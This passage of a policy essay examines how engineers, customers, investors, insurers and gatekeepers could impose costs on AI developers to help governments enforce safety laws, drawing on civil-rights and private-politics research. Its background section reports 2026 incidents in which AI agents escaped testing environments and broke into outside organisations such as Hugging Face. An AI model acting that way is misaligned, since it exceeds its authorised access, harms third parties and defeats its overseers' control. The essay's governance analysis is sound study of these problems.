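# Who can impose direct costs on AI developers, and how this helps governments enforce safety rules

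## What AI developers depend on, and why safety rules are hard to enforce

A handful of companies train the most capable general AI models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best known of these AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The European Union and several American states now have safety rules for them. These vary, but generally require a developer to look for catastrophic risks in its models, publish or file an account of how it handles those risks, and report serious incidents. Some developers have also made public commitments that governments rely on where they have no law.

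A government can enforce a safety rule by fining the developer, suing it or keeping its models off the market. Others can also impose losses on a developer. Engineers can stop work, customers can leave, insurers can refuse cover, and a town can hold up a data centre. These losses are direct costs, meaning that people impose them on their own initiative rather than on a regulator's orders. Whether direct costs can help a government enforce a safety rule depends first on what developers need to operate and which parts of enforcement governments cannot manage alone.

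The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) reached systems outside their developers' control. OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to hack as part of a test, but according to the public broadcaster KQED, it had not told them to break into another company's servers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, lists Meta among the companies with similar incidents.

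### What a developer needs

Most of what a developer uses comes from somebody else.

| What the developer needs | Who supplies it | What the developer uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Researchers, engineers and security specialists | Designing, training, testing and repairing models |
| Paying users | Individual subscribers | Revenue, and data on how people use the models |
| Business customers | Companies and public bodies | Larger contracts, and products that run on the models |
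| Capital | Investment funds, large technology companies, lenders, shareholders | Paying for computing before revenue covers it |
| Chips and computing | Chip designers such as Nvidia, chip factories, cloud companies | Training models and answering each request |
| Sites and electricity | Landowners, utilities, local authorities | Building and running data centres |
| Insurance | Insurers, and the reinsurers behind them | Covering claims, and reassuring lenders and customers |
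| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Selling in a market, building, using data |

Some of these suppliers are much easier to replace than others. A developer with millions of subscribers will not notice losing one, but very few companies can supply the chips for a large training run. Google needs fewer outsiders than Anthropic or OpenAI does, because it designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and has a profitable advertising business to pay for both.

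Governments fully control only the item in the last row. They partly control some of the others, as customers and as the authorities that approve building work, but private parties control most of what a developer depends on.

### The rules and their sanctions in December 2026

The European Union has the heaviest sanctions. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose" models, which can serve many different tasks, and requires providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the European market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher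 (European Commission, *Article 101*). A provider risks a fine if it breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or if it fails to hand over information properly.

So far the Commission has requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first binding requests to August 29. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Constantin writes that both had already volunteered documents, which the Commission's AI Office found insufficient. By early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A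 spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the summer's incidents. It exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption includes models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the exemption more narrowly. The official said that the rules do not apply during a test but do apply once the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. If the lawyers win that argument, the Commission will not be able to impose the 3% fine for the events that prompted its inquiry.

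California moved first among the American states. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that took in over $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risk. (The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.) The developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

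The company writes the standard it must meet, and it can rewrite that standard as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors. Auditors will have to register with the state, and some can seek a state credential as independent verifiers, but no developer has to hire one (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up the scheme and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside AI companies. In November the state recommended stronger legislation, including safety standards and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but these recommendations are not yet law.

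New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, WXXI News reported in October 2026. The original bill had larger penalties than California's law, up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, according to the technology trade group CCIA. Governor Kathy Hochul then made her signature conditional on an amendment, and IAPP's *The new frontier* treats the result as an example of California's approach spreading. Illinois went further on one point with SB 315, which is the first state law to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

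The federal government has a voluntary agreement instead of a law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty, though one proposal would use insurance to help enforce it.

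The federal government may also override the state laws with a federal rule on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the attempts so far, including an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House framework, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute, and the state laws remain in force for now. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would in its July 2026 text stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53 covers. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the bill with a Republican, said in November that she would turn it into a "floor", so that stricter state laws survive.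 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her co-author had not agreed by the end of the month, but that Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take over in January.

### Why enforcement is weak

Small penalties are the easiest weakness to measure. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July. At $65 billion a year, a company takes in about $124,000 a minute, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals roughly eight minutes of revenue. If obeying a rule delayed a new model, and the delay cost the company just 1% of one day's revenue, it would lose about $1.8 million, which is more than the maximum penalty.

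The European ceiling is far higher. At 3% of a $65 billion run rate, it would be about $1.95 billion, or eleven days of revenue. But the AI Act bases the ceiling on the company's turnover in the preceding financial year, while a run rate scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the two can differ widely. If its turnover in the preceding year had been $10 billion, the ceiling would be $300 million, whatever its revenue at the time of the fine. The company will also discount any fine by its chance of escaping it.

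Some of SB 53's supporters would say that this misses the purpose of the law. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think California was right to put reporting ahead of liability, because nobody yet has good data on AI incidents or good evidence about which safeguards work. The $1 million cap also limits only the state's penalty under the act and doesn't affect other legal claims. This is a fair defence of a first law, as long as the state receives the reports.

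No such reports arrived in the Hugging Face case. An official of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Attorney General has since announced an investigation of the hack. The statute defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, but this counts only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A reporting duty that does not cover an event like this break-in adds little to the data that Schwarcz and Wolff want.

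A wider problem is that regulators know less than the companies do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a response to this. Because developers hold much of the technical expertise, the state leaves them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check. The checking is the difficult part. OpenAI let in investigators from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Even the developer may be slow to find out about a problem. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before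 OpenAI traced it to its own test.

There are few experts, and they change employers. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Political reluctance has kept safety rules weak from the drafting stage onwards. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to him calling the dangers "hypothetical". Before passing the later SB 53, legislators cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah Republican's bill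 with similar duties cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

The reluctance has eased since the summer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53, and that the Utah sponsor plans to bring his bill back. SB 53 still has the penalties that the legislature passed in 2025.

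Developers also fear losing to other developers, and governments to other governments. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, Washington opposes state rules because it worries that regulation will discourage AI development. States have a similar worry. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned at a panel in December that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too hard. The European Commission has less to lose in this way because the two companies it is questioning are American. However, President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could add to the tension.

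## What a direct cost is, and when it gives leverage

Where penalties are too small to make a developer obey a safety rule, direct costs could add to the pressure. A direct cost is a loss of money, time, staff, inputs or permission that an actor causes by its own act. It gives the actor leverage if it can change the developer's decision by making refusal worse for the developer than compliance.

### What counts as a direct cost

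A fine is also a loss, but it is a separate item in the developer's calculation because a regulator or court imposes it. Public bodies can still impose direct costs in other roles. A ministry can stop buying a developer's model, as any customer might, and a county can use its power over land to refuse a permit for a data centre. A private lawsuit also counts as a direct cost because the injured person decides whether to sue and whether to settle, even if a judge orders the payment.

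Bad publicity costs a developer nothing until somebody acts on it, by cancelling a subscription, turning down a job or charging more for a loan. Such losses are often hard to trace to a campaign. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) reports that the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, avoids the word "boycott" because it found it too difficult to show companies that a campaign had hurt their sales. RAN attacks their reputations and brands instead. A company's decision therefore depends on the loss it expects, which may be larger or smaller than the actual loss.

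Unlike direct costs, persuasion works by changing what executives believe or want. An engineer who convinces a chief executive that a model is dangerous imposes no cost, and may achieve more than a strike would. But persuasion fails if the executive hears the argument and still disagrees.

Some cases are harder to place:

- **One replaceable engineer resigns.** This is a direct cost, since the company has to find and train somebody else. It is also tiny, and gives no leverage. A contributor to the forum discussion *What if AI safety employees unionised* remarks that American law makes it hard for an individual to sway a company's business decisions. The answer would change if the engineer were one of three people who understood a critical system, or if a hundred colleagues left too.
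- **Staff sign a petition with no threat behind it.** In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that he refuse any Pentagon contract to use Google's AI for classified work, as Andrias (2026) recounts in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. Are Scared of It, Too*. A letter like this is persuasion unless the signatories say what they will withhold if the answer is no, and the company believes them. The following month Google DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise. A union makes such a threat easier to organise, but causes no loss by existing.
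- **People who never paid announce a boycott.** Those who never used the product have nothing to withhold. Free users have a little: the developer loses data on how they use its model, and perhaps some future subscribers. It also saves the computing that their requests consumed, so their departure might even leave it better off for a while.

### Disruption costs and concession costs

A direct cost is only half of what a developer has to weigh. The political scientist Joseph Luders (2010), in the *Conclusion* to his book on the American civil rights movement, explains why movements succeed or fail by comparing two costs to the target. Disruption costs are what the target loses while it refuses a demand. Concession costs are what it loses by granting the demand. Each can be low or high, which gives four predicted responses:

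| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conform: the target follows local custom | Resist: the target holds out |
| **High disruption cost** | Accommodate: the target grants the demand | Vacillate: the target swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

A rule that requires developers to publish a safety plan might take a few weeks of lawyers' time to follow. If nobody outside cares, each developer will probably do whatever the others do. If large customers buy only from developers that publish, all developers will publish. A developer will resist a rule that would delay its main product by six months if there is no outside pressure. If its customers and staff threaten to leave, Luders' model predicts that it will vacillate, perhaps by releasing part of an evaluation, opening talks and disciplining staff organisers. A government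 that relies on private pressure to enforce a burdensome rule should expect token compliance, and will need some way to recognise it.

Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* tests the model on Northern Ireland in 1968. Civil rights marchers wanted fair access to public housing and a vote for every adult in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying rates, a property tax. The marches made the Unionist government look unable to keep order, and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, threatened to cut its funding and impose the voting reform himself. But conceding risked loyalist violence and the loss of the loyalist voters who kept the government in power. The costs of resisting and of conceding were both high, and the cabinet vacillated. It banned marches in Derry, then announced a Five-Point Plan that promised fairer housing and abolished the extra votes for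 companies, but left out the vote for every adult.

The loyalists' threat counted as a concession cost because they would carry it out if the government gave in. Private actors can also impose concession costs on an AI developer. If investors would withdraw their money when a developer delayed a model to follow a safety rule, the rule becomes more expensive to obey, which offsets some of the pressure to comply.

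People's opinions are a poor guide to their concession costs. Most white southerners preferred segregation, but Luders argues in *The Calculus of Compromise* that most of them lost little money or political power by giving it up, and that sustained organised resistance did not develop in most places. Similarly, a developer may lobby hard against a rule that it could obey cheaply.

### Private politics

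David Baron of Stanford University studied the same kind of conflict as a matter of business strategy. In *Private Politics* (2003), he used the title term for conflicts that the parties resolve without relying on the law or the government. Typically, a campaign group that wants a company to change its practices goes straight to the company or its customers because it expects to lose in the legislature.

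Baron and Diermeier later described such a campaign mathematically. The campaigners make a demand, promise a reward if the company grants it, and threaten harm if the company refuses. A company that cares only about profit concedes only if

profit after conceding + reward ≥ current profit − harm.

The harm and the reward together must therefore at least equal the profit the company gives up. Luders calls the harm the disruption cost and the lost profit the concession cost. The reward might be public praise or a promise to leave the company alone. Baron and Diermeier think campaigners rely mostly on threats partly because praise is worth little, since customers may not respond to an endorsement.

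Campaigners can impose direct costs on a company through its customers. Rainforest Action Network (RAN) wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, but few people buy timber from a brand they recognise. So RAN pressured better-known businesses, including Kinko's, Home Depot and Lowe's. When they agreed to stop selling old-growth products, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market and gave in. Campaigners can pressure an AI developer that sells mainly to other companies in the same way, by targeting those companies.

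Unlike Baron's private politics, which operates without the state, a private cost that helps enforce a safety rule works alongside the state. The legislature has already set out what the developer must do, and the developer may also be fined.

### The five conditions

A direct cost helps to enforce a safety rule only under five conditions.

| Condition | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Dependence | The developer needs what the actor provides and cannot easily replace it |
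| Joint action | Enough people or organisations withhold it together |
| Size | The resulting loss, added to any expected fine, exceeds the cost of complying |
| Conditionality | The cost falls if the developer breaks the rule and stops if it complies |
| Direction | The actor uses its power for the safety rule, rather than for another aim or against the rule |

The more a developer depends on each supplier or customer, the fewer of them have to act together to hurt it. A dominant chip designer could do this alone, while subscribers would have to leave in very large numbers. Taking part also has to be easy. Baron and Diermeier note that a motorist can easily avoid one oil company but can hardly stop buying petrol, which is one reason campaigners pick a single firm. Chatbot subscribers can switch just as easily, although their money may then go to a developer with a worse safety record.

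Whether workers' leverage helps a government enforce a rule depends on what they would strike over. Even if all 600 Google workers who signed the letter had been ready to strike, they would have been striking over classified military work, so a state could not have counted on them to enforce a duty to report incidents.

Conditionality is easy to overlook because a severe threat looks effective even if complying wouldn't stop the punishment. Scholars of international relations have studied it most closely. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, adds that the target must believe both that refusal will bring punishment and that compliance will prevent it. In a survey, they asked Americans to respond to an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents were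 more willing to accept China's demands when both the threat and the promise of restraint were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less so, while a history of restraint made the promise more believable. A survey about an imaginary crisis is weak evidence of how a company's board would behave, but the same reasoning applies. A supplier that could shut a developer down would have little trouble making its threat believed, but it might have more trouble convincing the developer that it wouldn't make further demands.

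*When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on nuclear diplomacy, gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. All three could apply to AI developers.

A developer may doubt that obeying a safety rule will end the costs it faces, for three reasons. First, it may face several demands at once. South Africa's apartheid government saw no point in giving up its nuclear weapons programme to escape sanctions, because it expected the sanctions over apartheid to continue. Similarly, a developer whose customers object to its military contracts and its use of copyrighted books, as well as its safety record, may doubt that obeying a safety rule will bring them back. Second, several parties may be able to punish the developer independently, so its staff may still act against it after it has satisfied its insurers. Third, conceding may reveal something new and invite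 further threats. This is a particular problem for reporting rules, since a developer that reports an incident as the law requires may hand evidence to people who want to sue it.

The book also suggests remedies. Whoever makes the threat can tie each punishment to one demand, show the target that it controls the others who might punish, and reveal what it already knows. For a boycott over a safety rule, the simplest version would be to say in advance what the developer must do to end it, such as file a particular report.

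### When a developer complies

These conditions can be put into a decision rule. A developer complies when

q · p · k · (1 − r) · D > C

where

- D is the loss if the whole group withholds what it provides;
- k is the share of the group that joins in;
- r is the share of the loss that the developer recovers by finding replacements;
- p is the chance that the group carries out its threat;
- q is the chance that the cost ends if the developer complies;
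- C is the cost of complying.

D and r measure dependence, k measures joint action, and p and q measure conditionality. Size is judged by comparing the left side with C. Direction determines whether an actor belongs on the left side, because an actor who would punish the developer for complying adds to C instead.

It is worth seeing why q multiplies everything else. Call the loss from a threat that the group carries out L, so that L = k(1 − r)D. A developer that refuses expects to lose pL. A developer that complies pays C, and may suffer the private loss anyway if the group does not stop, so it expects to lose C + (1 − q)pL. Complying is cheaper when

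pL > C + (1 − q)pL,

which simplifies to qpL > C. If q is zero, even a certain and ruinous loss gives the developer no reason to comply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group could cost a developer $10 billion if every member acted, but only 5% join. The developer would lose $500 million, or $300 million after recovering 40% through replacements. It sees an 80% chance that the group will carry out the threat, so its expected loss is $240 million. It also sees only a 50% chance that complying would end the matter, so complying would reduce its expected loss by $120 million. If complying costs $400 million, the developer refuses.

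Now suppose the government's expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) is $300 million, and the developer avoids all of it by complying. The expected fine alone is also too small to make the developer comply, but the two costs together come to $420 million, which is enough.

The fine also reduces the share of the group that must join before the developer gives in, from about 17% to a little over 4%. But the margin in the example is small. If q fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the private threat would be worth $96 million, the total would drop to $396 million, and the developer would refuse again.

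The multiplication treats 5% of the group as causing 5% of the loss, but a few specialists might stop a whole project. It also holds r fixed, although a company can replace ten engineers more easily than a thousand.

Adding the fine to the private threat is a bigger assumption, because each may affect the other. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) models a firm, a campaign group and a regulator that each choose when to act. In the model, the regulator steps in more often during a boycott, which in the example would raise the expected fine. The paper cites Nestlé, which did not credibly change how it marketed infant formula after years of boycotts, until governments intervened. India effectively banned its promotions in 2003. However, activism in the model is also a "strategic substitute" for public regulation, meaning roughly that more of one weakens the incentive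 for the other. The regulator saves money if the firm reforms voluntarily, so it has a reason to wait. If a regulator waited in the hope that pressure from customers would be enough, the $300 million expected fine would shrink just as the $120 million private threat appeared. The model covers whether to regulate a firm at all, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger for an existing safety rule.

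### What the decision rule leaves out

Some executives will not decide by weighing costs. Northern Ireland's minister of home affairs, William Craig, faced the same pressures as his colleagues, who wavered, but he consistently opposed the civil rights movement, lost his post over it and kept opposing it for the rest of his life. Turner and De Fazio conclude that Luders' model needs to include ideology and emotion, though they concede that Craig might also have been weighing costs and benefits, since his stand won him a following outside the government. Baron and Diermeier allow for people like him by assuming that some targets are "recalcitrant" and refuse on principle.

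Convictions can also make a company easier to influence. When RAN wanted an American carmaker to do more about climate change, it chose Ford over General Motors, even though General Motors had opposed climate measures more. It did so partly because Ford's chairman, Bill Ford, seemed sympathetic. This fits Baron and Diermeier's model, in which campaigners gain most from targets that are likely to give in, and make larger demands of them. In AI, the heaviest private pressure could perversely fall on the developer that already takes safety most seriously.

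A government also does not know C. The developer has a better idea, but it has a strong reason to exaggerate and may be unsure how long a safety test will take or what the test will find. In the example, suppose the government knows only that complying costs between $200 million and $600 million, with every amount in between equally likely. The private threat of $120 million is then certain to fail alone, the fine alone has a 25% chance of being enough, and the two together have a 55% chance. It is probably more realistic to think of private costs as raising the chance of compliance than as moving a developer from refusal to compliance at a known point.

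The most serious omission is that some developers may care more about winning a race than about near-term profit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that a careless developer could shift most of the cost of an accident onto its competitors, which gives it less reason to be careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer values winning at $50 billion and believes obeying the rule would cut its chance of winning by two percentage points. The cost of complying then rises by $1 billion to $1.4 billion, far more than the combined threat of $420 million.

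The decision rule still works with a larger C, but nobody outside the company can observe what its leaders think winning is worth. The kind of loss the developer faces also matters. A developer with patient investors can absorb lost subscriptions and keep its place in the race. Losing engineers or chips slows it down, so by refusing a safety rule it could lose the lead it was trying to protect.

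## How private costs help a government enforce a rule

The decision rule adds a private cost to the expected fine. Private parties can also help a government in ways that can't be expressed as an amount. Companies under pressure may stop fighting a law. A business partner may have to refuse to cooperate with a company until the company complies. Outsiders can supply evidence or bring cases that the regulator cannot, and a private agreement can fund inspections that the state is too weak to carry out.

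### Companies that stop opposing a law

Companies can block a law before it passes or keep its penalties low. Campaigners usually respond by lobbying politicians. Young and Schwartz (2014), in *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence*, argue that pressuring the companies can work better. A strike or boycott costs a company money, and if it lasts long enough, the company may prefer a law that would end the conflict. It then drops its opposition or lobbies for the law, so politicians face less resistance.

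In *Why Targeting Corporations and Government Institutions Can be More Effective than Lobbying*, a summary of their work, Schwartz and Young give the example of the Wagner Act of 1935, which gave most American private-sector workers a legal right to unionise. They write that large manufacturers eventually preferred legislation to strikes they could not control. Pressure from strikes mattered for enforcing the law as well as passing it, because employers were still contesting the Act in the 1940s. Schwartz and Young also discuss a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions, which passed the House but stalled in the Senate after environmental groups had courted a few chief executives without disrupting the polluters' businesses. They think a mass movement against the polluters might have changed the result, but a single failure can't show that.

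OpenAI has moved from opposing SB 1047 to asking for a stronger SB 53. This change fits the argument, but it is hard to attribute to any private cost because it followed a summer of break-ins that also brought investigations and bad publicity.

### Sit-ins, boycotts and the Civil Rights Act

Researchers have better evidence from the American civil rights movement, at least on whether private pressure changes what businesses do. In 1960 many Southern stores sold goods to black customers but would not let them sit at the lunch counter. On February 1, four students began a sit-in at a counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and within weeks thousands of others had done the same.

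Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, studied 334 cities in 14 states. They recorded which cities had a sit-in between February 1 and April 14, 1960, and which later desegregated at least one lunch counter. Sixty-six cities had a sit-in during that period, and no Southern city had desegregated its counters before it ended, so the protests came first. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 cities had desegregated at least one counter.

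Students might have protested where segregation was already weakest, so Biggs and Andrews controlled for other things that could explain both the protest and the result, including the membership of civil rights groups, votes for segregationist candidates, black residents' incomes and the number of black college students. With these controls, a sit-in multiplied a city's odds of desegregating by the end of 1960 by about five, which would raise a 10% chance to about 36%. The estimate is imprecise, since its standard error implies a range of roughly 1.5 to 16 times. But the effect was still 4.3 times when they compared cities only with others in the same state, and about seven times when they used a different organisation's list of desegregated cities. In their least favourable check, which left out one of the controls on black employment, it fell to 2.8 times and narrowly missed statistical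 significance.

The other results fit the idea that businesses were weighing costs. Desegregation by the end of 1961 was more likely where black residents had more money to spend. An organised white segregationist group in the county cut the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by five-sixths, and Luders had argued that stores feared a boycott by white customers if they gave in. Stores were also afraid to desegregate alone. In Austin, the managers of two national chains refused to do so unless locally owned stores joined them, and in Nashville six stores desegregated together. Sit-ins in nearby cities also made desegregation more likely, so some lunch counters desegregated without much local protest.

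Biggs and Andrews expect protest to have less effect on a target that does not depend on the protesters or their supporters. Downtown stores were vulnerable because they already relied partly on black customers, and the conflict kept white shoppers away as well. An AI developer is much more vulnerable to its own staff and large customers than to people who march outside its offices.

The study also measures what stores did, and offers little evidence about how Congress came to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned segregation in public accommodations. In *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, Young claims that business losses produced the Act. His main example is Birmingham, Alabama, where businesses lost millions of dollars in sales during five weeks of boycotts, sit-ins and marches in 1963. Sidney Smyer, a property tycoon who led the business elite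 towards a settlement, said he was "still a segregationist" but not a "damn fool". Business leaders then persuaded the city's politicians and officials to support the settlement. Protest spread to 40 states, and President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill that June.

The more common explanation is that pictures of police dogs and fire hoses turned white Northerners against segregation. Young replies that almost two-thirds of the public opposed the March on Washington three months later, and that the White House expected the bill to lose Democrats votes. Neither point is conclusive, because people can dislike a march and still support a law, and Kennedy may have been responding to disorder rather than to lost sales.

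The Senate vote also fits poorly with Young's account. If Southern businesses had wanted the law and moved their politicians, some Southern senators should have softened their opposition, but 21 of the 22 senators from the former Confederate states voted against the Act. There is good evidence that direct costs helped desegregate lunch counters and force the settlement in Birmingham, but much weaker evidence that the losses themselves moved Congress, rather than the disorder and publicity that came with them.

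### Gatekeepers

A government can also enforce a rule through a company's business partners. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A typical gatekeeper is an accountant who refuses to approve a company's accounts.

Gatekeepers are useful where fines are too small to deter the company itself, because they gain far less from a violation. A developer that skips a safety test might gain billions of dollars, while an auditor who approves it anyway gains only a fee. The auditor has a financial reason to refuse when

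d · G > F,

where F is the profit from approving, G is the auditor's loss if someone discovers that it approved a violation, and d is the chance of discovery. Suppose that the auditor would make $5 million and has a 10% chance of discovery. A penalty above $50 million would be enough, even if the developer stood to gain a hundred times as much. But a $1 million penalty, the most that SB 53 allows for a developer's violation, would be too small even if discovery were certain.

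If the law requires a developer to have the gatekeeper's approval to do business, a refusal also meets most of the five conditions. The developer has no substitute for the approval, nobody else has to join in, and the cost ends when the developer complies. That last feature is a large advantage over a boycott, which its organisers may be unable to call off.

This can fail because the company usually chooses and pays the gatekeeper, so it can look for a lenient one. This can also fail if the gatekeeper can't detect the violation. For example, an auditor working under limits like those OpenAI set for METR and Redwood Research might in good faith approve a developer that was breaking the rules.

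Some private firms already check on others to protect their own money. A review in the online law journal Jotwell cites banks that watch borrowers for illegal activity and insurers that watch the companies they cover. Regulators can make such checks compulsory. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes rules that require firms to include inspection rights in contracts with their business partners, and to pressure or punish partners that break the law. Van Loo sees this approach as promising for regulators with few resources, but warns that a badly designed scheme would give private firms a great deal of unaccountable power. A government could require cloud companies to inspect the AI developers that rent their computers, but some cloud companies also build their own AI models, so they might be inspecting their competitors.

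The auditors that California plans to register are not yet gatekeepers in this sense, because developers don't have to hire them. Compulsory insurance would make insurers gatekeepers if developers could not operate without it.

### Outsiders who watch the regulator as well

Private parties can also supply evidence or bring cases themselves. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument for giving them a formal role. It starts from a problem with cooperation between regulators and companies. Both sides can gain if the regulator overlooks technical breaches and the company, in return, makes real improvements that the rules don't spell out. Either side could gain in the short run by cheating, so cooperation usually develops only if they expect to deal with each other repeatedly. But these repeated dealings also make it easier for the company to win the regulator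 over or bribe it.

Ayres and Braithwaite cite a study of 96 Australian regulators. Agencies were more likely to cooperate with companies, and less likely to prosecute them, when the agency regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept visiting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. AI regulation looks much like these cases because it has a handful of developers and a shared pool of experts.

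Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent corruption, but this also breaks up the relationships that make cooperation possible. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism" instead, which gives a public interest group three powers:

- to see all the information that the regulator sees;
- to sit at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

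The group can then act against a company directly, and it can expose or embarrass a regulator that fails to act. The book's simplest example is workplace safety. Elected union safety representatives accompany the government inspector, receive the inspection report, and can take enforcement action themselves if the inspector wrongly fails to. Most Australian states had moved in this direction when the book came out.

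The group can be a business rather than a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms might be the right group to defend the quality of cars, because they know the product and suffer when it is bad. For AI, the equivalent could be a company that hosts or buys models. Hugging Face had early evidence of the July break-in, but a company in its position cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, so it has to persuade the state to act or find another legal claim. Staff who report violations can also give regulators some of the information they lack.

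Companies could capture the outside group too. To guard against this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for its place and showing all of them the terms of any deal. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they still underestimate the subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence. This seems a serious problem in AI, where a group would need expensive technical expertise and might come to rely on developers for money, access or future jobs. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical, and accept that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power or information of its own.

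### The Bangladesh Accord

Where a state can't inspect at all, private parties may have to do it. *Responsive regulation and developing economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) suggests that poorer countries could use campaign groups and local social pressure to make up for weak regulators. Clothing brands and unions tried something similar in Bangladesh, backed by a contract and funding.

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building outside Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Managers had ordered the workers inside the morning after cracks appeared. Bangladesh had few inspectors and enforced its building code poorly. Within weeks, foreign clothing brands and two international union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined the Accord, which covered about 1,600 factories.

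Unlike most corporate promises, it was legally binding. Its main terms were:

- independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings;
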